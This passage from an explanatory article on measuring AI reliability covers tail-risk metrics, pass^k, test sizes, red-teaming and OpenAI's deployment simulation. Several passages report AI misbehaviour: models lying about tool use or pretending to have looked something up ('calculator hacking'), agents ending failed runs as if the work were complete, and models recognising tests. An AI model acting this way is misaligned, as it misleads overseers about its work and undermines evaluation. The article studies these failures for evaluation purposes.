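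A has the lower tail average for every share below 95%, but B has the lower average over all outputs. So neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much risk the hospital will accept to reduce the average loss by 0.0025. If A's constant loss were 0.0975 or less, A would dominate.

### The worst of several outputs

A doctor who reads 20 summaries a day may want to know how bad the worst one is likely to be. The expected worst of $k$ outputs is

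$$W_k = E[\max(L_1, \dots, L_k)]$$

For A it is always 0.10. For B, a batch of $k$ independent outputs contains no failure with probability $0.95^k$, so

$$W_k = 0.05 \times 0.95^k + 1.00 \times (1 - 0.95^k)$$

This gives 0.0975 for one output, 0.43 for 10 and 0.66 for 20. Because the measure rises with the number of outputs, it is easier to relate to a real workload than the worst 5% of an abstract distribution.

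An evaluator does not need to run separate batches to estimate it. From $n$ independent test outputs, sorted from the lowest loss $L_{(1)}$ to the highest $L_{(n)}$, the average worst loss over every possible group of $k$ is

$$\hat{W}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, L_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which the $i$-th loss is the highest.

The expected worst of $k$ outputs can depend on whether they summarise different messages or the same one. For 20 randomly chosen messages, it is 0.66 whether B fails at random or always fails on the same 5% of messages and never on the rest. For 20 summaries of a single message, it is still 0.66 if B fails at random. If B always fails on the same 5%, repeating a message adds no new risk, and the expected worst is 0.0975 when averaged over messages.

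### One success or success every time

Programmers usually score code as pass or fail, and describe repeated attempts with pass@k (at least one success) and pass^k (success every time). For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If success has a loss of 0 and failure a loss of 1, pass^k is 1 minus the expected highest loss among $k$ attempts at the same task, and pass@k is 1 minus the expected lowest loss.

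Pass@k can hide extreme unreliability because it counts only the best of k attempts. Suppose one code generator always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first has a pass@20 of 80%, while the second has a pass@20 of 98.8% even though it fails four times out of five. The second's chance of solving a task 20 times in a row is practically zero, compared with 80% for the first.

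Pass@k is appropriate when a reliable check can identify a good attempt and the failed attempts do no harm. For example, a programmer might generate 20 versions of a function, test them thoroughly in isolation, and keep one that passes. Pass@k is not appropriate when a doctor receives a single summary and has no such check, or when an agent could delete a database on its first attempt, since a later success would not undo the damage.

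The gap between the two measures can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5 attempt ordinary desktop tasks ten times each. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%.

Some of that inconsistency came from the wording of the tasks. When the team rewrote the instructions to state exactly what the grader would check, the same agent's rate of succeeding three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. A low pass^k may therefore mean that the model reasonably interpreted a vague request differently each time, rather than that it is erratic.

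Pass@k can also hide real improvements. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on office tasks. Its success rate on single attempts rose from about 52% to 61%, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

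### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows the true success probability $p$, so evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task, and the evaluator wants its chance of eight successes in a row. The obvious method is to raise 0.8 to the eighth power, which gives 16.8%. The standard unbiased formula, for $c$ successes in $n$ runs, is

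$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures. So the formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use this example and take 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row would have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. "Unbiased" means only that the estimates would average out to the right answer if the evaluator repeated the ten-run test many times. Any single estimate can be far off:

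| Successes in ten runs | Unbiased formula | Raising the success rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Average over repeated tests, if the true rate is 80% | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The simple method gives the right answer in the row for eight successes only because the observed rate there happens to match the true rate. On average it gives 28.7%, which is far too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the method in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count one lucky run several times, as if each count were a separate run.

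Neither number is very reliable for a single task. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with true success rates from about 44% to 97%, and so with a pass^8 from 0.2% to 82%. Even with more runs, a single failure can change the estimate a lot. On one of Agarwal and colleagues' customer-support tasks, with 16 runs for each type of customer, the unbiased pass^8 ranged from 23% (two failures) to 50% (one failure).

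The unbiased formula is better for an average over hundreds of independent tasks, because its errors on individual tasks tend to cancel out. The simple method tends to overestimate, so averaging doesn't remove its error. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the number of runs grows relative to $k$.

The evaluator must also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If an agent always succeeds on one task and never on another, its average pass^8 across the two is 50%, but raising its overall success rate of 50% to the eighth power would give 0.4%.

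### The worst-performing group

None of these measures shows who receives the bad outputs. To find out, the evaluator divides the cases into groups, calculates the average loss in each, and reports the highest:

$$\max_g \; E[L \mid \text{group } g]$$

Suppose 10% of patients write in a second language. If all of B's failures are in their summaries, half of those summaries fail and the group's average loss is 0.525. If the failures are spread evenly across all patients, the group's average loss is 0.0975, the same as everyone else's. B's CVaR over the worst 10% is also 0.525, which is the highest average loss that any group of that size can have. The group measure gives a group's actual average loss, but only for groups the evaluator recorded.

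Ranking models by their worst group can give a different order from ranking them by their overall average. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on simulated office work in five fields. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall success rate, 66.5%, but succeeded in only 50.0% of attempts in travel and hospitality, its weakest field. Ranked by weakest field, it was fourth among the models the team had not trained. GPT-5.6 Sol, third overall, succeeded in at least 57.5% of attempts in every field. With about 100 tasks per field, though, the gap between 50.0% and 57.5% could easily be due to chance.

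Small groups make this problem worse, because the group with the worst result is often there by chance. If a model fails 5% of the time for everyone and is tested on ten groups of 20 patients, the worst group's observed failure rate will be about 13% on average. An evaluator who finds a group with a high failure rate should therefore test it again on new cases before concluding that the model performs worse for that group.

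Agarwal and colleagues had a customer-support agent fetch recent transactions for four simulated customers with different personalities. An automatic judge narrowly failed the agent with the impatient and aggressive customers and passed it with an analytical one. When they repeated the task 16 times with the impatient customer, the agent completed it every time. These results do not contradict each other, because the judge had scored the quality of the conversation as well as the outcome. However, one conversation was weak evidence that the agent had a problem with impatient customers.

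### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and an evaluator can apply the same formula to losses. It compares two randomly chosen outputs, with losses $L$ and $L'$:

$$G = \frac{E|L - L'|}{2\,E[L]}$$

The coefficient is 0 if every output has the same loss and close to 1 if a few outputs account for almost all the loss. It is 0 for A and 0.46 for B.

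However, it measures how unequal the losses are rather than how large they are. A model that left out the warfarin from every summary, with a loss of 1.00 each time, would also have a perfect score of 0. Improving a model can even make its coefficient worse. If B's developers reduced the loss on its 95 good summaries from 0.05 to 0, no patient would be worse off, but the coefficient would rise from 0.46 to 0.95. The standard deviation has the same fault and would rise from 0.207 to 0.218.

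The coefficient is more useful when combined with the mean. Multiplying the mean loss by $1+G$ gives the expected loss of the worse of two outputs, which is 0.10 for A and 0.143 for B. Nitsure and colleagues include this kind of combination among the measures that always agree with stochastic dominance. Once the evaluator knows how much harm there is, the coefficient alone can still help show whether that harm is concentrated on a few patients.

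### Whether tail measures change the ranking in practice

One can invent models that disagree to any degree. The evidence from real models is mixed, and most of it concerns neither medicine nor code.

In an early example, Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic scores to compare 12 models, now long obsolete, on general instructions. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure based on how often a model beats the others, but close to last in all the other rankings, including those based on tail averages. Like Model B, Flan-T5 won many comparisons narrowly and lost others badly. Win rate ignores the size of every loss, so this result is a stronger argument against counting wins than against using the mean. In Nitsure and colleagues' other experiment, on toxic language from five models, rankings by quantiles and by tail averages mostly agreed.

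The *SHARP* study compared means with tail averages. Abhishek and colleagues gave 11 models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three models, two of them among the 11, scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Ranking the models by CVaR over the worst 5% instead of by the mean swapped only two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude had a slightly better mean (0.449 against 0.463) but a worse tail (3.78 against 3.50).

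The paper emphasises that models with similar means can have very different tails, but its main results show little of this. The three pairs with the closest means differed in CVaR by 8%, 4% and 1%. Changing the scale of the loss mattered as much as changing the measure. The study's main score is a logarithmic version of a harm score that runs from 0 to 1. When the team calculated CVaR on the original scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B swapped places instead.

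*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a small medical study, compared three models on 200 questions of the kind patients ask. Their scores differed most among the riskiest answers. The larger models had higher scores at the upper quantiles, while the smaller ones gave fewer risky answers but occasionally more extreme ones. A quantile and a worst-case measure could therefore rank the models differently. However, the score measures risky language, such as telling someone to stop a treatment or go to an emergency room, and such advice is sometimes right.

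Repeated runs change the ranking most. Thinkingbox, a test by Li and colleagues, has 507 tasks such as processing a refund, changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records, and a program then compares the final database with the correct one. The team ran 18 models 20 times on every task. The table shows the six with the best single-run scores.

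| | Success in a single run | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks solved at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Of the 18 models, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, second on solving tasks every time, and eleventh on solving them at least once. Its fifth place is uncertain because the models just above it were within the margin of error. Its lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle column is much too large to be chance. On about three quarters of the tasks, Astra succeeded either every time or never, while GPT-5.4 had mixed results on about two thirds. Astra's failures are therefore easier to predict and avoid.

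The middle column shows the tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs, which is the unbiased formula's result for 20 runs. Li and colleagues chose the simple method for their published pass^20 because the unbiased formula gives zero to any task with a failure. The simple method raises GPT-5.4's figure from 25.2% to 30.6% but leaves the first two places unchanged. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the simulated customer, whose wording varied between runs.

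These results show that measuring consistency can change how current models rank, but they don't measure how severe the failures are. Pass^k gives the same score to an agent that fails to issue a refund and one that changes the wrong customer's account. In an analysis of almost 80,000 failed runs, 43% left a change in the records that should not have been there, and 85% ended as if the work were complete.

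So the evidence that repeated runs change rankings is good, but the evidence that severity in the tail changes them is much weaker. Even if the mean and CVaR put models in the same order, a hospital still needs to know whether the best model's worst summaries are acceptable, and a ranking can't show that. Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a limit on CVaR and excluding every model above it, whatever its average. An evaluator applying such a limit should use an upper confidence bound, because a model can look too good on any of these measures by chance.

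The table lists each measure with the question it is used to answer and the results for Models A and B. For pass@20 and pass^20, a loss of 1.00 counts as a failure and B's failures occur at random.

| Question | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the loss 0.5 or more? | Severe failure rate | 0% | 5% |
| What loss do 90% of outputs not exceed? | 90% quantile | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| How bad are the worst 5% on average? | CVaR | 0.10 | 1.00 |
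| How bad is the worst of 20 outputs likely to be? | Expected worst of 20 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Will at least one of 20 attempts succeed? | pass@20 | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Will all 20 attempts succeed? | pass^20 | 100% | 36% |
| How bad are outputs for the group that fares worst? | Worst group's average loss | 0.10 | Up to 0.525 for a tenth of patients |
| How unevenly is the loss spread? | Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.46 |

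## Choosing the test cases and how many to run

A failure rate or CVaR applies only to the kind of cases in the test. A clinic that wants to know how often its summariser leaves out a dangerous drug could test it on a random sample of last month's messages. It could also pick extra messages about risky drugs, or ask doctors to write messages that are likely to make the model fail. These tests can give very different failure rates for the same model, and only some of those rates help predict what patients will experience.

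### Three sources of test cases

A random sample of messages from real use gives each message the same chance of selection, so the sample's failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. But most messages are easy, so the sample will contain few hard ones. If 2% of messages mention a blood thinner, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 such messages.

An enriched sample contains more of the hard or high-risk cases. Say the clinic received 100,000 messages last month, 2,000 of which mentioned a blood thinner. It randomly picks 500 of those 2,000 and 500 of the other 98,000. The summariser fails severely on 20 of the blood-thinner messages and on one of the others. The raw failure rate, 21 in 1,000 or 2.1%, is far too high because the sample has far too many risky messages. To correct it, the clinic divides each loss by the message's probability of selection:

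$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{L_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages the clinic received, $L_i$ is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting message $i$. Each blood-thinner message had a 1 in 4 chance of being selected, so each of the 20 failures among them counts as 4, and the other failure counts as 196. The estimate is (20 × 4 + 196) / 100,000, or about 0.28%.

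The clinic learns a lot about blood-thinner messages this way, but 71% of its overall estimate comes from a single failure on an ordinary message. Enrichment makes the overall rate more precise only if most failures occur in the group with extra cases. The correction also requires knowing each message's probability of being selected. If a doctor had picked 500 messages that "looked tricky", nobody would know how many other messages each one represented. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a similar reweighting for AI tests when the existing cases do not match real use.

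For a coding agent, a random sample would consist of real requests from developers, mostly for small edits. An enriched sample would have more requests that involve databases, passwords or deleting files.

### Cases written to provoke failure

In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated this with AI agents that attacked 15 language models. For each model, the researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. An attacking agent had six tools for changing each question. For example, it could reverse the question, add a distracting story or insert a physiologically impossible detail. If the model still answered correctly, the agent read its replies and tried another change, for up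 to five rounds.

The models ended up giving wrong answers to 94% of the questions. Even the most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

The 94% figure doesn't estimate how many patients would get wrong answers, because the agent chose changes that were likely to cause a failure and kept making them until the model failed or the rounds ran out. Ten rounds instead of five would probably raise the figure without any change in the models. The study's hallucination test has a similar limitation, because it used prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hallucinate.

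Red-teaming can reveal kinds of failure. Reversing a question, for instance by asking which treatment is *not* appropriate, caused failures 60% of the time on average. This is a good reason to check how a summariser handles negation, as in "the clinic told her not to stop it". Evaluators can then use a random or enriched sample of real messages to estimate how often such failures occur.

Even when test cases are chosen at random from a written set, the results do not show how often a model would fail in practice. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios, chosen at random from 1,500 that three clinicians had prepared. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The random selection allows conclusions about all 1,500 scenarios, but nobody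 knows how often any of them happens to patients.

A red-team attack that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has carried out only one trial. How much that trial shows depends on how well the attack distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attack cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but 85% of acceptable ones, the factor is only 1.5. To measure these rates, testers need to try the attack on models they already know to be dangerous or acceptable, which few developers report doing.

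### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can approximate a random sample of a new model's use before release by replaying conversations with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They randomly choose user messages from recent conversations, keep everything up to each message and delete what came after it.
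2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A model judge with fixed instructions measures how often each known kind occurs, and those rates serve as the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge measures the rates in real conversations, so the team can check its forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team removed identifying details and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use.

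The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. The team compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

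However, three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content. These prompts had produced no failures of that kind with any of the models, so they could not show a change. This is a weakness of a small set of prompts, but on the other ten cases the challenging prompts were right seven times and the alternative nine times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the preceding model, GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). It was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose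 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which kinds those will be.

The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That estimate is encouraging, but an evaluator relying on the original forecast would have had no warning that it was so far off.

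The team registered its predictions before GPT-5.4's release, which makes the results more credible than a purely retrospective analysis. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the outcomes. It later found two errors in the data for its comparisons, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts in predicting rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047.

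According to OpenAI, the simulation also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The paper sets a higher threshold, about 1 in 35,000, for noticing an entirely new kind of misbehaviour, because it assumes that the audit will reliably find a new kind only if it appears at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 conversations checked. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming.

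Replaying an agent's work is harder because a new model might delete a real database during the test. For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. When a model judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

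A clinic could replay its messages much more easily, because a patient's first message doesn't depend on which model will summarise it. The clinic can run a new summariser on last month's messages and get almost exactly the outputs that summariser would have produced at the time. Evaluators without access to real traffic can use public conversations, but the results are less accurate. Estimates from replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

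### What a test without failures rules out

If a summariser fails severely on a share $p$ of messages, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen messages include no severe failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a test of 300 cases without a severe failure rules out only severe-failure rates above about 1% (3 divided by 300), with 95% confidence. A model that fails severely in one of every 200 cases on average would still pass such a test about 22% of the time.

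The table lists how many independent cases an evaluator must run to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is within a given limit. If one case fails, the evaluator needs over 50% more cases.

| Limit on the severe failure rate | No failures in the test | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 10 per million | About 300,000 | About 474,000 | About 630,000 |

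Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors £5 per note, so checking 300,000 summaries at that rate would cost £1.5 million. When a limit on failures is strict enough to need that many checks, evaluators usually need methods for estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe.

The numbers also hold only if the judge catches every severe failure. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $3.3/n$.

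Comparing two models takes even more cases. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. A test of 300 cases may be enough to show that a model meets a 1% limit, but far too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor.

### How many cases reach a quantile

The same reasoning works for graded losses. The chance that all $n$ cases have losses below the 95% quantile is at most $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. With 59 cases, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the highest observed loss is at least the 95% quantile. At the same confidence, the 99% quantile requires 299 cases and the 99.9% quantile requires 2,995. Engineers call this Wilks' formula, and *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) applies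 it to measurements of radioactivity.

If the worst of 299 random summaries has a severity of 2, for example, the clinic can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of summaries would score higher than 2. The sample doesn't show how much higher those summaries could score.

The highest loss also varies a lot from test to test. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 cases. Each new sample has a 50% chance of producing a higher maximum than the one before. Using the second-highest loss as the bound gives a steadier result, but bounding the 95% quantile then requires 93 cases.

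These are the smallest tests that can give a bound, but they are too small to estimate the average loss in the tail (CVaR). The worst 1% of 299 cases is only about three outputs, so a single missed allergy could determine the estimate.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 outputs, but they contain less information than outputs for 1,000 different questions. How much less depends on the *correlation within a question*, $\rho$, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. It is 1 if repeated runs of a question always give the same result, and 0 if every question has the same chance of failure. For $N$ questions with $m$ runs each, the effective sample size is

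$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 questions, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. Even unlimited runs could not raise it above 200, because the test would still cover only 100 questions.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. Treating all the runs as separate problems made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. The team used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at a higher one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan,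 Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on one set of tasks.

Changing a few details of a test case also adds little new information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines maths problems made from templates by swapping names and numbers. Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. With 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard error by only 2%. An evaluator who makes 1,000 patient messages by changing the ages and drugs in 20 originals would probably gain little precision from the extra messages too.

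The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and Kaur warns against putting it into the exact formula for a test without failures. A safer approach is to count each question as one case, which fails if any of its runs fails. If none of 100 randomly chosen questions fails in ten runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 3% of all questions would produce a failure in ten runs. The same limit applies to the failure rate per output, which can't be higher than the share of questions that would fail.

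Repeated runs matter more when the evaluator only wants to compare agents on a fixed set of tasks, because all the uncertainty then comes from variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

### Dividing a budget between inputs and repeats

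The best number of repeats depends on what a new question costs compared with another output. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the number of runs per question that gives the most precise average. In terms of the correlation, it is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new question}}{\text{cost of one more output}}}$$

Both costs include checking. If an expert charges £20 to write a question, a doctor charges £5 to grade each output, and the correlation between outputs for the same question is 0.5, the best number of outputs per question is two. The table shows what a budget of £3,000 would buy.

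| Runs per question | Questions | Outputs | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 133 |
| 10 | 42 | 420 | 76 |

A clinic with thousands of stored messages can add test cases for almost nothing, so it should normally run each message once and spend its money on grading. Running each case several times makes more sense for coding tasks that take an engineer days to build and a computer minutes to grade. For Zhou and colleagues' problems, five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one more output.

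An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can estimate it from a pilot with two or three runs per question. Repeated runs are also necessary to measure pass^k, or to find out whether failures are random or always affect the same inputs.

It is sometimes better to run some questions more often than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. On a coding benchmark, this method narrowed the intervals by a median of 30.6% compared with random sampling at the same cost. *Position* (2025) suggests running each question a few times, then spending the rest of the budget mainly on the questions with the most varied results.

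Allocating runs by how much results vary in a pilot works well for estimating an average but can miss rare failures. If a model answers a question well in all three pilot runs, the question appears to have no variation and gets no further runs. The model could still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving a catastrophic answer to it. An evaluator looking for severe failures should set a minimum number of runs for every high-risk question, regardless of the pilot results.

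### Design errors and how to spot them

MeQSum and MBPP have been public for years, so a current model may have seen the answers in training. Two signs of this are a much better result on a public test than on new cases of the same kind, and a large drop after a small change in wording. When Pan and colleagues told models that more than one MedQA option could be correct, the median score fell from 86% to 80%, but three models' scores fell by more than 35%. The new instruction also made the questions somewhat harder, so a drop alone does not prove that a model had memorised the answers.

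**Settings that differ from deployment.** Test messages are often tidier than real ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. An evaluator can run a similar check and compare the length, language and subjects of test messages with those of real ones. If the two sets differ in known ways, a statistical correction may be possible.

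If a test of 1,000 messages finds no severe failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the overall rate is at most 0.3%. If only 50 of those messages came from patients writing in a second language, the bound for that group is about 6%. Readers may miss this if a report gives only the total number of cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) explains that 95% confidence in each group's bound does not give 95% confidence in all the bounds together. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten, an evaluator needs 99.5% confidence in each. For a 1% limit, this raises the number of cases needed per group, all without a severe failure, from 299 to 528.

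Stopping a test once the result looks good makes a model more likely to pass by luck. An evaluator might plan to stop after 299 cases if there are no failures, but continue to 473 after one failure and to 628 after two. Each of these results would meet the 1% limit if the test size had been fixed in advance. But with three chances to pass, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again increases the risk further. If the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt without improving it and runs a new test of 300 cases each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten tests will have no failures.

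Warning signs include an unusual number of cases, no written plan from before the test, and no mention of earlier attempts. An evaluator who wants to check results during the test can use "anytime-valid" bounds, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does for software. These bounds remain valid however often the evaluator checks, but they require more cases than a test of fixed size.

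## Estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its summariser fails severely in one of every 10,000 messages or one of every 100,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 already takes 300,000 messages without a failure, and measuring such a rate takes far more. For a true failure rate $p$ and $n$ independent runs, the standard error as a share of $p$ is

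$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the test finds. A standard error of a tenth of the true rate requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes ten million runs, the figure Kim and colleagues give for plain sampling. Even then, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 100,000.

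Several methods need far fewer runs, but they all rely on an assumption about where the failures are or how they are distributed.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the evaluator tests mostly inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweights the results to recover the true rate. The clinic's extra blood-thinner messages were a simple case. The general formula is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

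Here $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use, $Q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/Q$ is the input's weight.

Suppose one message in 1,000 says that a patient has *not* stopped taking a blood thinner, and the summariser omits the "not" in 1% of these. If it has no other severe failures, its rate of severe failure is 1 in 100,000. The hospital builds a test of 20,000 messages, half of them of this kind, and about 100 fail. Such messages are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so the hospital gives each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is the correct rate. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. An ordinary test would need about ten million messages to be as precise.

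This works only if the hospital knows where the failures are. Suppose the summariser also fails on one in 200,000 of the other messages, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is now 1.5 in 100,000. The test has only 10,000 of these other messages, so there is a 95% chance that the summariser fails on none of them. The estimate then stays at about 1 in 100,000, which is a third too low, and its calculated margin of error does not account for the missed failures. In the remaining 5% of tests, an unexpected failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 11 in 100,000. The hospital will run only one test, so it cannot rely on the estimates averaging out to the true rate over many.

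### Learning which inputs cause failures

An evaluator who doesn't know where a model fails can try to find out by looking for patterns in its mistakes. Kim and colleagues did this with maths problems built from nine templates, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers. In most templates, failures clustered on a few values, much as one model's errors clustered on the fraction 2/7. In a problem about a coffee recipe, 86% of the errors made by another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. The model unnecessarily converted the single cup of water into teaspoons.

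To find such values automatically, the team used the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw variants at random, with every name and number equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the weights to correct for any oversampling.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, then draw again. The team did this for ten rounds.
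4. Mix some of the original distribution back in. If it makes up 10% of the final mixture, no failure can have a weight above 10, so a surprise can't distort the estimate without limit.

The biggest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. Savings for every other combination of model and template were below 18-fold, and many were below threefold. These figures somewhat overstate the savings because the team picked the most efficient test sizes after seeing the results.

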